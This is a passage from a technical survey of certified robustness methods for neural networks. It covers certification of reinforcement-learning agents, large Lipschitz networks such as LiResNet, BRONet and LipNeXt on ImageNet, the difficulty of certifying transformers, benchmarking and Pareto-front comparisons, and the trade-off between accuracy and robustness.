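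A second method adds noise to a whole episode. Over H steps, the attacker's changes have a combined ℓ2 length of at most ε√H. CROP plays 10,000 noisy episodes without an attacker and uses their returns to bound the returns under attack. With H = 500, noise of standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.05, the median return under attack is at least the 13th percentile of the noisy returns, since Φ(−0.05 · √500) ≈ 0.13. At ε = 0.2 the required percentile is about 0.0004%, which is too low to estimate from 10,000 episodes. A similar bound on the average return is much looser, subtracting 89% of the full range of possible returns at ε = 0.05.

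A more serious limitation, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, is that these episode-level bounds do not hold against an adaptive attacker, who reacts to what happens during the episode. The bounds therefore do not cover the SA-MDP's adversary, which chooses each perturbation after seeing the current state.

CROP's tree search does cover such attackers:

1. At each state, use smoothing to list every action that a change of size ε could cause.
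2. Follow each of these actions to its next state and repeat until the episode ends.
3. Take the lowest return over all the branches as the certified return.
4. Raise ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and extend the tree.

The search requires a deterministic environment and certifies only one starting state. Its running time can grow exponentially, and some runs took four to five days. Wu and colleagues limited Atari episodes to 200 steps and the pole-balancing and driving tasks to ten steps. On Freeway, the search certified a return of 2 for a RADIAL agent at ε = 1.2. On Pong, it certified a non-zero return only for a small range of ε.

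The confidence also falls as the tree grows. With 95% confidence at each state, a certificate that depends on 20 attackable states holds with a probability of only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The threat model allows an attack at every step, although Wu and colleagues argue that real attackers can usually perturb only a few. Requiring higher confidence at each state would largely solve this problem but make the radii somewhat smaller. Running time is harder to reduce, because the certificate applies to the smoothed agent, which needs the same 10,000 evaluations for every decision. Each set of 10,000 took between two and nine seconds.

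### Evaluation problems and current standing

Much of the evidence for robustness depends on weak attacks. The PGD attack used on Atari is designed to change the agent's action, whether or not the new action is harmful. Oikarinen and colleagues found that an ordinary agent trained with the A3C algorithm kept a perfect score on Pong under this attack, even with perturbations of 3/255. However, none of its actions were certified at 1/255 and its greedy worst case was −21, so its true worst return could be almost anything.

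"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss" reports that RADIAL-PPO beats SA-PPO on the robot tasks Walker2d and Hopper, but it tests both only with an attack that changes the action as much as possible. That is a weak test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same attack lowered ordinary PPO's return on Walker2d only from 4,620 to 4,469, while an attack that first learned which actions were harmful lowered it to 914.

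The greedy worst case is a better test but not a bound. In a small experiment on Freeway, a full search gave the same result at three radii, but at two others the greedy value was too high in 3 of 40 episodes. Oikarinen and colleagues object to the term "certified defense" because training with bounds provides no certificates for unseen data. An agent can compute an action certificate for each new observation as it runs, but these certificates don't bound its return.

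Another approach is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) alternates between training the agent and training such an attacker. Liang and colleagues criticise this approach for roughly doubling the computation and experience needed. On the Walker task, they report that WocaR-RL earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than a later method of this kind, with about half the samples and running time. WocaR-RL's agent lowered its body, while the other method's agent learned to hop on one leg, which they suggest may be a sign of overfitting to its attacker.

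*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still uses the SA-MDP, with an ℓ∞ ball, and counts the SA-PPO, RADIAL-RL and WocaR-RL papers among the most closely related work. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, also includes RADIAL-RL. Research on certifying returns continues with *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), which addresses the problem for risk-sensitive agents and classes training-based defences as empirical, separate from methods that provide guarantees.

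## Certified training on ImageNet and in large models

Making an ordinary network larger usually makes it more accurate. For years this hardly worked for certifiable networks.

Interval bounds loosen with depth, and the tighter linear relaxations take too much compute to train large networks. According to *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness as a security measure, these methods worked only with certain architectures until recently, and only a few recent ones work with activations other than ReLU. The largest dataset reported for bound-based training is the 64 × 64 version of ImageNet that Gowal and colleagues used. The largest networks trained this way include Mirman and colleagues' 100-layer residual classifier and the seven-layer network with 17 million parameters that MTL-IBP uses on CIFAR-10.

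Lipschitz networks can have far more parameters, but the extra parameters have added little certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, a CPL network with 236 million parameters certified 64.4% of images, compared with 64.3% for a LOT network with 18 million. On TinyImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2%, less than the 24.7% certified by a Sandwich network with 39 million.

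### LiResNet and BRONet

LiResNet, from 2023, was the first network to bring deterministic guarantees to full ImageNet. Its main change is to the residual block. A conventional block computes x + g(x), where g contains activations, and the usual Lipschitz bound for it is 1 plus the constant of g. LiResNet puts only a single convolution W in the branch and applies the activation after the sum. The block is then one linear map,

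x + Wx = (I + W)x

and power iteration can estimate the norm of I + W directly.

Suppose W rotates its input by 90 degrees and shrinks it to a fifth of its length. The conventional bound on the Lipschitz constant of I + W is 1.2, but I + W stretches vectors by only √(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02. Over 12 such blocks, the conventional bound grows to 8.9, while the bound computed directly from I + W grows to 1.27.

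LiResNet certified 35.0% of ImageNet images at 36/255, but its gains also levelled off beyond about a dozen blocks. Hu, Leino and colleagues suspected that the remaining slack in each block's bound compounds with depth and over-regularises the network, so they added eight fully connected layers at the end to increase capacity. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 73.4%, and making those layers orthogonal and residual raised it to 75.6%. Sixteen layers were hardly better than eight. Layers that mix distant parts of the image, which they tried as a substitute for attention, added at most 0.3 points.

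BRONet (2025) adds a logit-annealing loss, a length-preserving pooling layer and the block reflector layer it is named for to LiResNet. Lai and colleagues introduced these changes one at a time on ImageNet, starting from their own LiResNet run at 35.3% certified accuracy. The loss raised it to 36.6%, the pooling layer to 37.1%, and the block reflector layer to 37.6%. The loss therefore contributed more than the block reflector layer.

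### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson introduced in 2026, has up to two billion parameters. It has no convolutions, and its optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by the exponential of a skew-symmetric update matrix.

Computing that exponential exactly at every step would take too long. But large networks train with small learning rates, so A is usually small and a few terms of the series are enough. The optimiser chooses the number of terms from ‖A‖, the square root of the sum of A's squared entries:

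| Size of the step | Approximation to exp(A) |
|---|---|
| ‖A‖ below 0.05 | I + A + A²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | add A³/6 |
| 0.25 to 1 | add A⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | exact exponential |

With ‖A‖ just below 0.05, the shortest series stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million. After 10,000 such steps, the error could reach 0.2% per matrix, and it would compound across layers. The optimiser therefore replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data.

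The optimiser also uses Lookahead, which steadies training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so LipNeXt adds up the recent steps A, halves the sum and multiplies the earlier weights by the exponential of the result. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.4% without Lookahead, and to 72.3% without the regular re-projection.

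LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel to combine information from neighbouring pixels. This choice follows from the theorem that a small single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. A length-preserving convolution is an orthogonal matrix whose columns are shifted copies of the kernel, so any two columns must be perpendicular. If the kernel had several non-zero entries, two of these copies would overlap only where the last non-zero entry of one meets the first of the other, and their inner product would be the product of those two entries, which is not zero. So the kernel has a single non-zero entry, which must be 1 or −1.

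This argument works if the kernel is at most about half as wide as the image, so that the copies do not also overlap by wrapping around the edge. The published proof has a gap because it shows only that the entries add up to 1 or −1 and their squares add up to 1. The entries 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also meet both conditions, and a kernel with these entries preserves length on an image three pixels wide.

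One LipNeXt block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart. Adding a constant does not change the distance between two inputs.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels in each of the four directions and leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Undo the mixing with the transpose of R, so that each block shifts a different combination of the original channels.
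5. Multiply by another orthogonal matrix M, add a bias and apply the activation.

Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, possibly because it removes information about position.

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. At β = 0.5 it can reproduce MaxMin when combined with a rotation. For the pair (1, 3), rotation gives (−2, 4)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (2, 4)/√2, and rotating back gives (3, 1). The default is β = 0.75, but the choice matters little, since values from 0.5 to 1 gave between 72.5% and 73.2%.

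These operations are fast on current hardware. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson could train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which LiResNet sometimes overflowed. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which take more memory. On eight H100 graphics cards, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

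### Results on ImageNet

The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. For LipNeXt, the two radii required separately trained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | none | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet with orthogonal dense layers | 83M | 2 million | 49.0 / 38.3 | – |
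| BRONet | 86M | none | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | 2 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | none | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | none | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy only half a point higher than BRONet trained with generated images, although it has 23 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is almost five points higher. Its eight-point gain at radius 1 is over a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, so that gain reflects both a better design and a network 40 times as large.

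Comparisons at similar size suggest that LipNeXt's design helps. With 64 million parameters and no generated images in its training data, LipNeXt reached certified accuracies of 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.0% on TinyImageNet at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with slightly more parameters, reached 70.6% and 29.0%.

To study size alone, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1. With 32 layers, certified accuracy rose steadily with width:

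| Width | 1,024 | 1,456 | 2,048 | 2,896 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 22.9% | 24.5% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

Each step roughly doubles the number of parameters and adds 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helps less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 64 layers reached only 26.9% and 128 layers 26.8%. Among models with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best. On all 1,000 classes, doubling the parameters from one to two billion added 1.3 points at radius 1. At that rate, certifying half of all images would take about 21 more doublings, so relying on size alone is not practical.

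Randomized smoothing is still well ahead on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues' original version from 2019 certified 37% of images at radius 1, almost 15 points more than the largest LipNeXt. It certified 49% at radius 0.5, while BRONet with generated images certified 21.6% at a smaller radius, 108/255 (about 0.42). Later smoothing methods, which use diffusion models to remove the added noise, do even better.

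The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.25, Hu, Leino and colleagues certified 69.5%, compared with 61.0% for the original smoothing method and 79.3% for the best later version. At radius 1, their network reached 35.1% and the best smoothing method 39.8%. Smoothing gives only probabilistic guarantees, and its certification is so slow that researchers usually test it on about 1% of the ImageNet validation images, while they can test Lipschitz networks on all of them.

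### More data

Much of the recent progress on small datasets comes from images that a diffusion model generates in the style of the training set. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained such a model on each dataset and had it produce images for each class. An ordinary classifier scored how well each image matched its label, and they discarded the worst 20%. The best mixture was three generated images for every real one:

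| Training images | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| Equal parts | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| Three generated per real one | 78.1% | 50.1% |

The comparison is not entirely fair to methods that use only the original data, because the scoring classifier was pre-trained on 940 million other photographs. But filtering accounts for only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points.

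Hu, Leino and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify. Lipschitz networks tend to underfit, and hard or unusual images use up capacity that could go towards a robust decision boundary. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) argue instead that the main problem is generalisation, and that robust classification needs more examples.

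In their extreme case, each input has d − 1 large features, all either 1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign is the label. The label is also a function of the large features, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, but that function follows no pattern. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature to label every input correctly. A robust classifier cannot rely on that feature, because an attacker can set it to zero. It has to learn the function of the large features instead, and it can only guess for combinations it has never seen. With 23 features in total, the large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, so 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them and robust accuracy stays below 51% on average.

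Real images share this property to some degree. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of the test images correctly. The remaining faint signals are useful for classification but too small for a robust network to rely on.

When Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. They kept the total computation constant, so longer training does not explain the gain. Generated images help less. Adding four million of them to the 50,000 real ones is more than six doublings, which would suggest a gain of about 30 points, but BRONet gained fewer than eight. Prach and Lampert also saw the gains flatten when they added generated data without enlarging the network, and they suspect that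 the images' lower quality is partly responsible.

Network capacity does not seem to limit certified accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 data. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, Prach and Lampert's fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even at radius 1, but did much worse on test images. Similarly, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images in the training data, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at every radius tested. Large networks therefore need more data to benefit from their size, at least on small datasets.

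Theory also suggests that robust networks need to be large. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a result known as the law of robustness. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples with d inputs each, more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Under fairly general assumptions, its Lipschitz constant is then at least on the order of

√(nd/p)

Fitting n training examples of dimension d takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. For ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 190 billion, roughly a hundred times the parameter count of the largest LipNeXt.

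These numbers are probably too high, because images do not vary freely in every pixel. Prach and Lampert estimated from distances between neighbouring images that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of only about 28. Using that for d would reduce the requirement to 1.4 million parameters, which would fit with their network's success on the training set. The law also concerns only the fit to training data, so a large enough network may still not be robust on new images.

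### Why transformers are hard to certify

Transformers are the standard architecture for the largest models, but their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each token, a vector that represents a word or a piece of an image, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax of dot products between tokens, so changing one token also changes the weights, and the effect on the average grows with the size of the other tokens.

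Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, t and −t, and set all the layer's own weights to 1. The token at 0 gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If it moves to a small value h, its output moves to about

(1 + 2t²) · h/3

The change is 67 times as large as h for t = 10 and 6,667 times as large for t = 100. Three tokens are enough to rule out a Lipschitz constant, although Luo and colleagues attribute its absence to unlimited sequence length. Layer normalisation, another standard component, has a similar problem because it divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

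One remedy replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. The resulting bound no longer depends on the size of the tokens, but it still grows with their number. LipsFormer (2023), designed for stable training rather than certification, uses scaled cosine similarity and also replaces the normalisation, residual connections and initialisation. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites several newer attempts, including LipshiFT, a 2025 vision transformer based on shifts, and work on 1-Lipschitz self-attention. It also cites a 2026 proof that the softmax function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the problem lies in the dot products rather than the softmax. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

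### Interval bounds over long contexts

Some language models read text with a fixed-size state instead of attention. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* examines whether interval bounds remain useful for these models when the text can be arbitrarily long. The answer depends on how the state changes at each step.

In Mamba, a well-known model of this type, each number h in the state follows a rule of the form

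new h = a · h + u, with a between 0 and 1

where a and u depend on the current token. If a is 0.9 and u is uncertain by 0.1 either way, the uncertainty in h settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, however long the text is. The interval is also exact, given the intervals for a and u. Any slack comes from computing those intervals, not from repeating the rule.

In models whose state rotates, however, a box has to grow to contain the rotated box, and this growth can compound even while the true state shrinks. In one example with a two-number state, the state shrinks to 85% of its length at each step, apart from new input of size ε. The true state never exceeds 4.7ε, but the box grows by 20% per step and exceeds 20,000ε after 50 steps. Disks avoid this because a rotated disk is still a disk. For LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, the paper constructs a case in which the box eventually becomes at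 least 0.94 wide, however small the uncertainty in the input.

The paper also trains small models with a certificate that covers any number of repetitions of a context, even if the attacker alters each one differently. On one task, models based on a simplified recurrent unit called minGRU kept more than 80% clean accuracy, and adding the context lowered their certified accuracy by only a few points. Two of three Mamba models fell below 78% clean accuracy. The minGRU models' robustness came with a loss of memory, and after 4,096 further tokens they retained no detectable trace of the document they had processed.

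## Comparing methods fairly and measuring the cost in accuracy

Every certified training method has at least one setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Examples are the weight on the interval bounds, the size of SABR's small box, and the margin used in a Lipschitz network's training loss. Published clean and certified accuracies therefore depend on how the researchers chose this setting as well as on how good their method is.

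Two CIFAR-10 networks from the comparison by Hu and colleagues show the problem. AOL uses layers that may shrink but never stretch their input, and LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices. The table gives their clean accuracy and their certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, in per cent.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
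| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

LipNeXt leads AOL by 13 points on clean images and trails it by almost six at the largest radius. Hu and colleagues point out that AOL's lead there comes with much lower accuracy elsewhere. But the table doesn't show how AOL layers would do with a loss tuned for small radii, or how LipNeXt would do with one tuned for 108/255.

Training each method at many settings makes the comparison fairer. One configuration dominates another if its clean and certified accuracy are both at least as high and one is higher. For example, 70% clean and 50% certified accuracy dominates both 60%/50% and 70%/45%, but neither of those two dominates the other. The configurations that no other configuration dominates form the Pareto front.

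### The same conditions for every method

Published comparisons also differed in training and certification. Researchers usually copied competitors' results from earlier papers, which had used other verifiers and time limits, and often reported the best result from three random seeds. For the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues put the main ℓ∞ methods into one code base and tuned each of them. They used the same seven-layer architecture, verifier and random seed for every method, and a common training schedule for each task.

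The older methods gained the most on MNIST at radius 0.3. In the original reports, the number of images IBP failed to certify was 8.2% higher than for the best newer method. After retuning, it was 2.5% higher. Most of IBP's gain seems to come from tuning. With the old settings, the new code certified 93.2% of images, compared with the published 93.1%, and tuning raised this to 93.8%.

The newer methods kept most of their advantage at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP, which mixes adversarial and interval losses, led IBP by 8.4 points of certified accuracy, down from 10.4. On TinyImageNet, its lead fell from 8.2 points to 7.9. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it fell from half a point to 0.1.

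The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certifiably trained networks on MNIST at radius 0.3. Of 10,000 images, 452 could not be certified for any of the six networks, whereas there would be almost none if the failures were independent. Each network failed on about 620 images, so roughly three quarters of its failures were shared by all six. Differences of a few tenths of a point between networks come from the small number of images on which only some of them fail.

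CTBENCH still reports one configuration per method, chosen mainly for certified accuracy. For STAPS, which combines SABR with an attack inside the network, retuning at 2/255 raised certified accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.7. Such a result doesn't show whether the method improved or only moved to a different point on the same tradeoff curve between clean and certified accuracy.

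### Comparing whole fronts

Kaulen and colleagues searched for the fronts directly, using their open-source training library CTRAIN. Their optimiser fits a statistical model that predicts both accuracies from the training settings, then tries the configuration that should extend the front the most. For each method and task, they trained 300 networks in three separate searches. They varied the learning rate, the training radius, the lengths of the training phases, the strength of the attacks, and each method's own trade-off setting.

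The search used fast incomplete verifiers because running a complete verifier on every network would have taken too long. A complete verifier then checked only the distinct configurations on the resulting front, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations per method for comparison with earlier work, and the last column shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

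| Task and method | Earlier reports | CTBENCH | Pareto study |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
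| SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255: IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the joint Pareto front of all four methods. SABR does better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. The older CROWN-IBP came much closer to both at 2/255, where its gap to MTL-IBP shrank from more than nine points to less than four. CROWN-IBP and IBP both benefited from keeping some weight on the ordinary loss, a practice later researchers had dropped.

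SABR gained eight points of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. CTBENCH's earlier tuning had achieved only half a point of that gain, so even a systematic search can leave a method far below the accuracy it can reach.

Progress has stalled at 8/255. All four methods contribute to the joint front, and IBP, the oldest, has the highest certified accuracy in the last column. MTL-IBP has about three points more clean accuracy than IBP. On MNIST at 0.3, the best IBP configuration certified 94.0% of images, as many as any newer method.

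The fronts are also provisional. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the fast verifiers' ranking of configurations agreed only weakly with the complete verifier's (rank correlation 0.33), so the search may have discarded some of the best networks. The search also trained each configuration only once. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds, the standard deviation reached half a point, and they treat smaller differences as ties.

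This matters for AD-CERT, the 2026 method that learns from an adversarially trained teacher. Melis and colleagues compared it with CTBENCH's figures rather than the new fronts, and its average lead over the best earlier ReLU method on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet was only 0.37 points. At 2/255 and 8/255, its certified accuracy is about half a point higher than that of any method in the table's last column. On TinyImageNet, its clean accuracy (40.1%) and certified accuracy (28.2%) are both lower than retuned SABR's.

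Distillation may still extend the fronts. CC-DIST, the other method with a teacher, reached 43.8% clean and 27.9% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, beating SABR's other listed configuration (42.1% and 27.4%) on both. Which method is best will remain unclear until someone tunes the distillation methods with the same budget.

### Tuning on the test set

Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. The network that scores best out of 300 on those images is partly lucky, so its accuracy on new images will tend to be lower. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice in their main study to keep their results comparable. To measure its effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a random fifth of the training images for tuning and the test images only for the final evaluation.

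The fronts tuned on the test set dominated the new ones for every method at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise. If the held-out images were also left out of the final training, that could explain part of the gap. The inflation affects the absolute figures most, but it can also distort rankings, since a method that gets more tuning has more chances to score well by luck.

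### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results need separate rankings

An ℓ∞ change of size ε to a CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean length of up to √3072 · ε ≈ 55.4ε. Certificates therefore convert between the norms in both directions, but with large losses:

- An ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of r/55.4.
- An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only r, because the attacker may spend the whole change on one value.

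An ℓ2 radius of 108/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. The best LipNeXt network, trained with generated images, certifies 55.8% of images at that radius. AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at the slightly larger ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, without generated images. Conversely, AD-CERT's result guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, while the smallest radius in the usual ℓ2 tables is 18 times larger. Each network looks weak in the norm it was not built for, so a single ranking would mostly reflect the choice of norm.

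The ranking of randomized smoothing also depends on the benchmark. It is well ahead of deterministic methods on ImageNet in ℓ2. But Mao and colleagues cite results for an adaptive version that certified at most 52.0% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.4% for MTL-IBP.

### How much clean accuracy the proof costs

Adversarially trained networks let us separate the accuracy lost by making a network robust from the accuracy lost by making its robustness provable. The table shows clean accuracy for the same seven-layer architecture, with the first two columns from Mao and colleagues and the last from Kaulen and colleagues.

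| Task and radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 78.7% | 54.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 39.8% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training accounts for 13 of the 37 points of accuracy lost, and certified training for the other 24. In CTBENCH, the two kinds of network were about equally robust under attack at this radius (35.9% and 36.0%). The extra 24 points are therefore lost in making the network one a verifier can handle, not in increasing its measured robustness.

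Mao and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted images and found that certified training improved accuracy on local distortions such as blur, noise and pixelation. But it made networks less reliable under changes in brightness and contrast, which shift the whole image far outside the certified region.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that even the best possible classifier may have to give up accuracy to be robust. Their argument uses an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

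Averaging the weak features reduces the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. The strong feature barely changes, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

To do better than 95% on clean inputs, a classifier must trust the weak features when they contradict the strong one. On clean inputs this usually means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Under attack, the same contradiction appears whenever the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, then

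robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced the training method TRADES the same year. It splits the robust error into the share of inputs that the network misclassifies and the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Its loss adds a weighted penalty for changes in the network's output near each input. Adjusting the weight is another way to trade accuracy against robustness, but the split alone does not prove that reducing one part of the error must increase the other.

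Classifying real images may not require a choice between accuracy and robustness, since a nearest-neighbour classifier can be both correct and robust at 8/255 on every CIFAR-10 image it stores. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue that a Lipschitz constraint does not rule out such a classifier. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions. They also proved that for any decision boundary between two classes, under a mild technical condition, there is a 1-Lipschitz function that has that boundary and has slope 1 almost everywhere. One such function is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, and its certificates equal the true distances.

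A 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-100 with random labels fitted 99.96% of them. This shows that a network can memorise arbitrary labels under the 1-Lipschitz constraint, but not that it will classify new images well.

In their account, the loss determines the trade-off. They multiply the scores by a factor τ, the inverse of the temperature, before applying cross-entropy. With a large τ, the network behaves like an unconstrained one and aims for accuracy. With a very small τ, the loss for an input x with label y and score f(x) is approximately

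ln 2 − τ · y · f(x)/2

Minimising this objective maximises the average certified radius, with misclassified inputs counting as negative, so large radii on easy inputs can make up for mistakes on hard ones. Béthune and colleagues proved that for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, every optimum of this objective misclassifies almost half of the inputs. On CIFAR-10, changing τ traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy in small networks. With well-chosen loss settings, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% clean accuracy.

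The two arguments are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues describe data on which no classifier can have both properties. Béthune and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constraint adds no further restriction on the decision boundary. Neither paper explains how to learn a robust boundary from limited data. Béthune and colleagues prove that a classifier that abstains below a margin m can generalise regardless of the network's size, but their bound on the complexity of such classifiers grows like (3/m)ⁿ for n inputs. With 3,072 inputs, the bound is far too large to guarantee anything for a realistic training set. Enlarging LipNeXt without adding data lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255.

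The argument also does not cover networks trained with interval bounds. The bounds restrict which functions these networks can learn, so part of their lost accuracy comes from the method rather than the task.

### Giving up certainty to save computation

Randomized smoothing keeps more accuracy on large images but requires thousands of forward passes per certificate. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce this computation by weakening the guarantee. Their proxy certificate approves an input if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. It guarantees that, on average over future inputs, at most a chosen share α will be approved even though an attacker has changed their label.

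To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled clean images. Only the images that it cannot certify could lead to a false approval, so they raise the threshold until the proxy rarely approves noisy copies of those. Because an attack could make approval more likely, the observed rate has to stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

where r is the ℓ2 radius, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the normal distribution function. With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% at r = 0.14 but only 0.08% at r = 0.75. Confirming such a low rate would take about 1,200 calibration images, and they used 200 to 500, so the basic method certifies nothing at that radius.

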